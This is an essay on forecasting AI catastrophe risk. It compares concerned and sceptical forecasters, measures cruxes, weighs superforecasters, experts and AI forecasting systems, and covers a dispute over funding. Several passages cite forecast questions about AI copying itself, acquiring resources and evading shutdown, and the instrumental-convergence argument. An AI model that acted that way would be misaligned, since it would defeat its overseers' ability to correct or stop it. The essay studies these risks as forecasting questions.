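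Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and their summaries of their opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents had written. Rosenberg and colleagues cite this and the long hours of discussion as evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation, which they call "moderate evidence" in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because people can list an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

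### How to measure a crux

A good crux has a realistic chance of happening and would change people's forecasts a lot. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance of a warning sign by 2030. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if the sign appeared and 10% if it didn't. Their overall forecast must then be:

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%

The forecast will rise by 14 percentage points if the sign appears and fall by 6 if it doesn't. The expected squared change is:

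0.3 × 0.14² + 0.7 × 0.06² = 0.0084

This is also how much the person expects the answer to improve their Brier score. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would improve it by an expected 0.16 × 0.84, or about 0.134, which is the largest expected improvement possible. Learning the answer about the warning sign provides about 6% of that.

An alarming event can be a poor crux if it is very unlikely. A sign that would raise the estimated risk from 10% to 50%, but has only a 1% chance of appearing, scores about 0.0016, a fifth of the first sign's score.

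Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure because squared changes give almost no weight to small probabilities. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk, but its squared change is 900 times smaller than that of a rise from 15% to 18%. Their published figures match the expected improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score. In one example, a forecaster called Alice puts the risk at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. She would raise her risk forecast to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. That question is worth about 2% of the maximum, similar to the concerned group's best questions.

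A sceptic can't expect the answer to any question to change their forecast by much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### What the best cruxes were worth

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four questions. The table shows median answers to some of the more informative questions. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

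| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
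| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

The question about evaluators narrowed the gap the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, under the aliases Yael and Blake. Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance that the evaluators would report the finding at 31.5%. She would raise her risk forecast to 30.5% if they reported it and lower it to 19.4% if they didn't. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and the chance of the finding at 15%, and would barely change his risk forecast either way.

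The current gap between them is 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 points if the evaluators found these abilities and shrink to about 19 if they didn't. The researchers combined the two participants' probabilities of that finding into a single estimate of 22%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point smaller than now. On their logarithmic measure, the reduction was 5.35%.

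Even this small reduction depends on combining the two probabilities. If Yael is right that the finding has a 31.5% chance, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, while if Blake is right, it falls to about 20.9. The expected gap narrows only because they disagree about how likely the finding is, and most of the narrowing comes from the case where the evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

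The 5% figure is for a single question. Several questions together might explain more, but nobody asked participants how they would respond to a combination of answers. The questions' separate effects can't be added up, because many of the events would tend to occur together.

Each group said it would learn most from whether people like its own members changed their minds. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast at all if that happened, and learning the answer would be expected to widen the gap between the groups by about 10%. Participants probably meant that if people whose judgement they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, there would likely be a good reason, rather than that they would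 simply copy their peers.

Some popular topics didn't work as cruxes. The median person in each group wouldn't change their forecast if US growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required testing before AI systems were deployed. The groups disagreed sharply about whether world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070, with medians of 43% and 2%. But ten participants thought such growth would be a bad sign for the risk, eight thought it would be a good one, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was on the way.

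People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Participants considered a scenario in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk in this scenario was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast without the disasters. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, but policy was the most common reason they gave for lowering them during the project.

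### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
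| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

The two groups gave similar totals but feared different outcomes. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in a way that made life much worse by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. But they gave only a 0.02% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by then, compared with 12% in the concerned group. Many participants also acknowledged that a forecast covering 1,000 years is hardly more than a guess.

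Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. Even if AI could do almost all cognitive tasks, many important ones might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI might also need physical abilities, which could take much longer to develop than cognitive ones. Societies might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave a 20% chance of either outcome, and the concerned group gave 4%.

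### Different starting points

Some of the disagreement is about how to reason when there are no close precedents. The sceptics usually listed the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. If five things must go wrong and each has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the risk of catastrophe is about 3%. If five things must go right with the same chances, humanity has about a 3% chance of survival and the risk is about 97%.

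A sceptic can make extinction look less likely by splitting it into more steps and multiplying their probabilities, without reducing the uncertainty about each step. A worried researcher can make survival look less likely in the same way. Participants would therefore have to argue about what happens by default before multiplying probabilities.

The two groups also chose different precedents. The sceptics pointed to how slowly societies adopt new technology and to past fears that came to nothing, such as the worry that computers would fail in the year 2000. The concerned participants pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics accepted that this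 was possible but wanted to see it happen before giving it much weight.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. By that scheme, the dispute in FRI's project was mostly causal. The two groups broadly agreed that powerful AI was coming, and many sceptics thought that even a 1% risk was too high. They disagreed about whether such AI would develop goals that led it to kill people, and whether anyone could stop it.

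### How much of the dispute is about speed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. LEAP's panelists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. As in the XPT, a catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
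|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

These two forecasts for 2100 are close to the XPT's medians of 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. But a disagreement about speed alone would explain the XPT's gap only if the superforecasters were certain of slow progress and the experts were certain of rapid progress. Suppose one person gives rapid progress a 70% chance and another gives it 20%, and both expect slow progress otherwise. If they share the LEAP experts' view of the danger in each scenario, their forecasts for 2100 will be 7.6% and 3.6%. Their large disagreement about speed produces only a twofold difference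 in risk, while the XPT's groups differed almost sixfold.

The XPT's follow-up survey supports this. FRI asked participants for the chance of human extinction if AGI, here meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares their medians with what the same people had said about AI extinction in the tournament:

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
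|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six when early AGI was assumed. Adding another century to the forecast period reduced it to just over two. Superforecasters therefore seemed to expect a long delay between AGI and any extinction, much like the sceptics in the later project.

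The comparison isn't exact, because the follow-up question didn't require AI to be the cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1% in the tournament. If they took the follow-up question literally, the assumption of early AGI may have barely changed their forecasts.

Speed therefore matters in two ways: how soon AI will match people at most work, which is mainly what LEAP's scenarios vary, and how quickly such AI could become powerful enough to overwhelm humanity. The second seems to explain more of the dispute about extinction this century, but even accounting for it, the groups disagree about whether AI would have any reason to harm people. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 even in the rapid scenario. The concerned group in FRI's earlier project, who weren't told to assume rapid progress, gave a 32% chance of a much worse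 event, the death of more than 60% of humanity.

The difference in risk between LEAP's two scenarios doesn't measure how much a government would reduce that risk by slowing AI down, because a world with slow progress might also have different politics or more cautious companies. But panelists did argue in their written reasons that rapid progress would leave less time to adapt.

### Very low forecasts and self-selected experts

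In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander compares the XPT's results with his own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction from AI. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for all causes by 2100, 16 times the superforecasters' figure. Alexander found it awkward that both XPT groups' estimates were so far from his own and from those of people he trusted.

The lowest forecasts are very hard to defend because they require extraordinary confidence in one's own reasoning about a technology that doesn't exist yet. One sceptic in FRI's project initially put the risk at one in a billion by 2100. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure of an argument that AI can't kill everyone, but would put the risk at 10% if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then 0.1%, a million times that sceptic's figure.

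The same objection is much weaker against the typical sceptic, whose final forecast was 0.12%, or the XPT superforecasters, who forecast 0.38%. Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but correcting that mistake wouldn't bring their risk forecasts near the concerned group's, since they put the chance of extinction at only 1% even when they assumed AGI by 2070. Critics also need to show that superforecasters are wrong about what AGI would do.

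Sceptics reply that the people who give high estimates are self-selected, since those who fear AI most are the most likely to work on its safety. Agreement among safety researchers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

But a self-selected group can still be right, because people who study a danger closely may be worried by evidence that others have missed. LEAP's experts are a better guide to typical opinion than either group in FRI's project, because FRI chose most LEAP experts for their professional standing. Their forecasts of 2% and 10% are too high to support the view that only a small, self-selected community takes the risk seriously, but they are well below the concerned group's 32%.

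Superforecasters think AI will probably cause serious harm. In LEAP's survey, their median chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some panelists expected early disasters to lead to protective measures before AI could kill 10% of humanity. The median expert and superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

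## Using the results to decide whom to trust

Policymakers who can't settle the arguments about AI themselves still have to decide how far to believe each group. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how Philip Tetlock faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock collected forecasts he could check, waited for the outcomes, and published the results in 2005. According to Harford, the experts had done no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Policymakers can collect AI forecasts in the same way, but they also need a rule for deciding how much to trust each group once the outcomes are known.

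### From outcomes to odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, provides one:

new odds = old odds × (first group's probability of what happened ÷ second group's probability of what happened)

The odds compare the chances that each group is the better guide. Suppose a policymaker starts by trusting two groups equally. The first gives an event a 60% chance and the second gives it 20%. If the event happens, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of the first group, and the policymaker's trust in it rises from 50% to 75%. If it doesn't happen, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the second group, which gave that outcome an 80% chance while the first gave it 40%. A policymaker who started at 4 to 1 in favour of the second group would still prefer it after the event happened, but only by 4 to 3.

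The rule can't show that both groups are poor guides. If an event was almost certain to happen and the groups gave it 10% and 1% chances, the result favours the first group by 10 to 1, although both were badly wrong.

The absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence about which group to trust. If one group gives a catastrophe a 10% chance by some date and the other gives it 0.1%, the absence of one by that date favours the second group by only 99.9/90, or about 1.1 to 1. It would take 22 independent results like this to reach 10 to 1. The XPT's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.35% among AI experts and 0.01% among superforecasters, so if none happens by then, the result will favour the superforecasters by 1.003 to 1.

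Questions about warning signs distinguish the groups better. In FRI's 2023 project, the concerned participants gave a 25% chance that evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics gave a 1% chance. Such a finding would favour the concerned group by 25 to 1, while its absence would favour the sceptics by about 1.3 to 1. Even if 25% were exactly right, evaluators would make no such finding three times out of four, and the result would then slightly favour the wrong group. Policymakers therefore need results from many questions.

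### When many answers are little evidence

Forecasters who read the same reports and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose all their errors have the same variance and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* judgements is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the errors in people's judgements have a correlation of 0.3, fifty judgements are equivalent to about three independent ones (50/15.7). A thousand would be little better, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Recruiting people who make different mistakes helps more. If the errors of 25 safety researchers and 25 economists had a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between the groups, their fifty judgements would be equivalent to about six independent ones. A policymaker who prefers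 one group therefore still has a reason to ask the other.

*Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) lists correlation between experts among the major challenges in combining forecasts. Nobody knows the correlation for AI forecasts, but it could easily be above 0.3 on questions about the overall pace of progress.

Questions can overlap in the same way. If the XPT's four AI outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the four questions count as about two independent ones, and the ratio falls to roughly 9 to 1. The formula is only a rule of thumb here, because it describes errors in an average rather than probabilities of events.

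How harshly to judge superforecasters depends partly on why their forecasts missed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, which the blog counts as a failure. Some of the experts it consulted treat these misses as "one big correlated failure" and expect later forecasts to be more accurate. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly works badly for AI, and that reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computing power and data) has worked better.

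Superforecasters deserve almost as much trust on AI as they did in 2022 if the first explanation is right, and considerably less if the second is. More benchmark results from the same few years can't easily show which is right. Questions that aren't settled by fast progress in language models would help more. In Active Site's laboratory trial, for instance, every group of forecasters overestimated the result, and superforecasters came closest.

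### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

The XPT's organisers hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts were more credible. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose views on long-term risk to believe.

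A correlation near zero means that the accurate forecasters weren't concentrated on either side. They might still be better than the others at judging long-run risk, but we can't tell because nobody knows the right answer. Still, giving the accurate forecasters in the XPT more weight would produce about the same estimate of risk as weighting everyone equally.

The test could also have missed a modest relationship. With at most 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. The 38 resolved questions measured skill imperfectly, which pushes any observed correlation towards zero, and many of them had nothing to do with AI.

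Accurate benchmark forecasts would also be limited evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the safety community's good forecasts persuade a policymaker to raise the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 60%. The LEAP experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, so the policymaker's estimate of the risk would rise only from 4.4% to 6.8%. To go much higher, the policymaker would also have to accept the safety community's view of the danger, which benchmark scores don't test.

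Other evidence on long-range forecasting is thin. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill therefore seems to persist for most of a year, but a forecast for 2100 covers a period about 90 times as long. Astral Codex Ten calls a study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot" in research on longer periods, and adds that people would still have to trust the study and expect it to generalise.

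For the 2020 research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress*, experts ranked how best to validate forecasts as the most important question in the field and the most feasible to study. A specific question in the agenda was whether near-term results could validate longer-term forecasts before these resolve. In 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still described the use of track records on long-run questions as an open problem. It recommended frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

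The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will be a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over one or two years also forecast well over five to eight, and whether the best medium-term forecasters hold different views on existential risk.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Instead of choosing between whole groups, organisers can give each person a weight based on past answers. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed for combining expert judgements. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the procedure:

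1. Experts give their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest and for about ten test questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions or will learn them during the study.
2. The five percentiles divide the possible values into six intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them.
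3. The analyst calculates how likely a mismatch at least as large as the observed one would be if the expert were perfectly calibrated. This probability is the calibration score.
4. The analyst also measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, which gives an information score.
5. The expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' distributions.

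For step 3, if *sᵢ* is the share of the *N* true answers in interval *i* and *pᵢ* is the expected share, the analyst calculates:

2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* × ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom. The table gives the scores for three imaginary experts who answer ten test questions. The misses are split equally between answers that are too high and too low, and the other answers are spread fairly evenly.

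| True answers outside the expert's 90% ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.82 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.26 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.01 |

If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 80 times the weight of the third. A common cut-off of 0.05 would exclude the third. Information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three within a panel, so nobody can make up for bad calibration by giving very narrow ranges. But the second expert keeps a respectable score despite missing four times as often as a 90% range should. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions can identify only large differences, but argues that ten is enough because experts' time is limited and differences within panels are usually large.

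He compared his weights with equal weights in 58 studies from 2006 to 2021, with 615 experts and 693 test questions. His weights did better in 53 of the studies on a combined measure of calibration and information. He used the same questions to set and judge the weights, which favours his method. But when researchers set the weights on some of the questions and judged them on the rest, they still found a difference that chance would almost never produce.

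Cooke and his colleagues also checked whether experts really differ in skill by shuffling each panel's answers at random among its members a thousand times. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones in ways chance can't explain, but he estimates that the experts may have been equally good in a fifth to a quarter of the studies.

Cooke is testing his own method, and other researchers are less enthusiastic. McAndrew and colleagues report that elaborate ways of combining forecasts have generally improved only marginally on a simple average, and that researchers haven't agreed on a best method.

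The classical model is also difficult to apply to AI. Its calibration test assumes that an expert's errors on different questions are independent. If the errors on ten benchmark questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the ten provide less information than three independent questions would. An expert who was too cautious on all ten may have made a single mistake about the pace of progress. Organisers could reduce the problem by adding questions on revenue, regulation, laboratory work and employment, but they would still have to assume that calibration on the test questions carries over to the questions they care about.

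Rosenberg has been disappointed with the accuracy of both typical experts and superforecasters in predicting AI capabilities. He said in April 2026 that FRI was using LEAP to identify "Top AI forecasters" and hoped to report on this soon. FRI doesn't appear to have published the results.

Policymakers should expect forecasters selected for their past accuracy to do less well in future than in the period used to select them. If scores on one set of questions have a correlation of 0.3 with scores on the next, someone who scored two standard deviations above average on the first set should score about 0.6 standard deviations above average on the second. After several years in which AI exceeded most forecasts, a ranking will also favour people who always expect fast progress. FRI could guard against this by choosing its top forecasters using the questions from 2025 and 2026, announcing their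 names, and reporting how they do on questions that resolve in 2027.

### AI systems as a third forecaster

AI systems could offer a third opinion, and they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger noted in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected one to two. Neither gave probabilities. If Cowen meant a 70% chance within two years and Silver meant 5%, AI matching top forecasters in that time would favour Cowen by 14 to 1.

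By July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claimed that AI superforecasters had already arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute responded with results from ForecastBench, its test that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. Harford gives overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people.

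Calling these systems indistinguishable from the superforecasters is a weaker claim than calling them equal. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a result at least this unfavourable to it 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's system the figure is 14%, so that system may well be somewhat less accurate than the superforecasters.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts to clients, disputes the claim. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes several objections:

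- **An old human score.** FRI last collected superforecasters' answers in July 2024 and has used statistical extrapolation since. FRI agrees that this becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round for autumn 2026.
- **Forecasters working alone.** The superforecasters answered largely by themselves and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments found that teams do better than individuals.
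- **Easy questions.** One question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment's clients ask about new situations with little data.
- **Copying.** AI systems may score well by repeating the prices on prediction markets.

There is firm evidence that an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, copied market forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that when the model received these forecasts in its instructions, its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and 26 of its 122 forecasts were identical to the market's. If its errors are as closely related to the market's as its answers are, combining the two forecasts is barely better than using the market's alone. Nobody has shown whether the leading systems of 2026 do the same.

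The comparison is also unfair to AI because, as one reader pointed out to the Forecasting Research Institute, it compares a single model with the median forecast of many superforecasters. Such a median is usually more accurate than any one superforecaster.

Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human score by having professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. In the 2026 results, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so choosing good forecasters mattered far more than adding more.

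These live results deserve more weight than tests on past events. An earlier Metaculus review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, found that most claims of parity relied on questions that had already resolved, where the answer can leak into a system's training data or search results. In September 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times. The best AI systems now seem close to the best people on short-run questions, sooner than superforecasters expected. In a LEAP survey published in February, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would pass the human mark by 2028, according to FRI, as quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

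An AI system that forecasts elections well may not be a good judge of the dispute about AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress just as top human forecasters have, so their forecasts aren't independent. FRI's staff told Astral Codex Ten that instructing a system to adopt the safety community's fast timelines doesn't work either, because the system raises every AI-related estimate without working out what those timelines imply.

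Conditional questions, which policymakers need most, are another weak point. FRI found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Cassi has since told Astral Codex Ten (*Open Thread 461*) that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, but sales aren't evidence of accuracy. FRI is testing forecasts of cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one decision changed. This could show whether a system can predict the effects of a decision, at least in a simple world with fixed rules.

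### The dispute over funding

Comparing forecasts is useful only if someone uses the results. In April 2026 a forecaster who had led the rankings on Manifold, a prediction market, for about a year argued that effective altruist funders should stop paying for forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it and said it had achieved little. Work on other causes had lifted families out of poverty, saved lives from malaria and got hens out of cages, he said, but he knew of no important decision that forecasting had demonstrably improved. He thought people kept funding it because it was an enjoyable part of their culture and felt productive.

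His case deserves attention partly because it goes against his interests. He had made money on prediction markets, and he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. But much of his evidence concerns platforms and betting markets, where people trade on basketball games and the price of bitcoin. It applies less directly to paid expert panels, which answer questions chosen for their importance.

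Rosenberg replied with examples of use. Much of the evidence is private:

| Claimed use of FRI's work | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as models become more capable | Few details |
| Advice to senior US national security officials | No details |
| Presentations to US and UK government bodies | Rosenberg names some of them but gives few details |
| A call for research proposals on better AI benchmarks | The funder's public document cites the XPT |
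| Reports for policymakers and newspaper articles | Readers can check the citations |

The call for proposals from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the best public example of forecasts influencing a decision. The XPT had suggested that AI would soon saturate most existing benchmarks and that progress on them wouldn't resolve the disagreement about AI's effects. Rosenberg said he had been told that this played a part in the foundation's decision. But Coefficient Giving also funds FRI, so the example doesn't show that forecasts influence people who weren't already interested in them.

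*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the XPT's forecasts and treats the XPT as the "gold standard" for estimating the future risk of biological catastrophes. The XPT's own results don't support such a strong description, because they haven't shown that its participants can forecast risks decades ahead.

Several people objected that influence isn't necessarily beneficial. One thought AI companies' safety policies were poor with or without FRI's advice. Another suggested that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made the policies worse. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work with the companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agreed. FRI shares confidential case studies with its funders, who judge them, but outsiders have to take both the case studies and the funders'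 judgments on trust.

Rosenberg compares FRI with think tanks and data publishers, whose influence is also hard to trace. He argues that it makes sense to spend a small fraction of AI policy funding on finding out which forecasts to believe. The grant of about $1.1 million for LEAP is roughly 0.1% of $1 billion, so it would pay for itself if LEAP's results made $1 billion of spending more effective by a greater percentage than that. The critic distrusts such arguments because people are bad at estimating small percentages.

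Both have a point, because the potential benefit is large enough to justify a modest cost, but after years of funding it is reasonable to ask for evidence. FRI could provide some without revealing secrets by asking officials to write down their plans before and after they see a set of forecasts. An independent reviewer could then publish how often the plans changed and, later, whether the changes helped. Rosenberg himself says he is uncertain whether forecasting research will have enough impact.

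### Deferring to groups or judging their arguments

Policymakers can combine the two groups' forecasts, weighting each by how much they trust the group, although the choice of formula can matter as much as the weights. At the end of FRI's 2023 project, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The table combines these figures in two common ways, using the ordinary average of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds.

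| Trust in the sceptics | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The ordinary average suits a policymaker who thinks one group is right but doesn't know which. A policymaker who is 90% confident in the sceptics would still put the risk at about 2%, which is about 17 times the sceptics' own figure. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups are making noisy estimates of the same quantity. Cooke says the laws of probability don't settle how to combine experts, and he compares it to designing a bicycle, which has to obey Newton's laws but can't be derived from them.

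Whether policymakers defer to a group of forecasters should depend on the question. They can choose whom to trust about next year's benchmark scores by looking for good recent records, giving little weight to how persuasive anyone sounds. Records barely help them choose between groups forecasting catastrophe by 2100, so they also have to assess each group's reasons. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the XPT suggested trusting Samotsvety's higher estimates of risk, guessing that its members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology. Both would be sensible reasons if true.

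Judging forecasters by their arguments is also risky. Harford notes that experts and AI systems can both give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. A policymaker may also find one side convincing only because they share its assumptions. Policymakers can reduce these risks by looking for questions that can be checked soon and whose answers would change forecasters' minds, such as whether AI systems try to avoid shutdown in realistic tests.

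Deference can also reduce the information it relies on. If economists and superforecasters copy each other, their errors become almost perfectly correlated, and a hundred forecasts contain little more information than one. Organisers should therefore collect each person's forecast and reasons before showing them anyone else's. Policymakers could also take part. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation.
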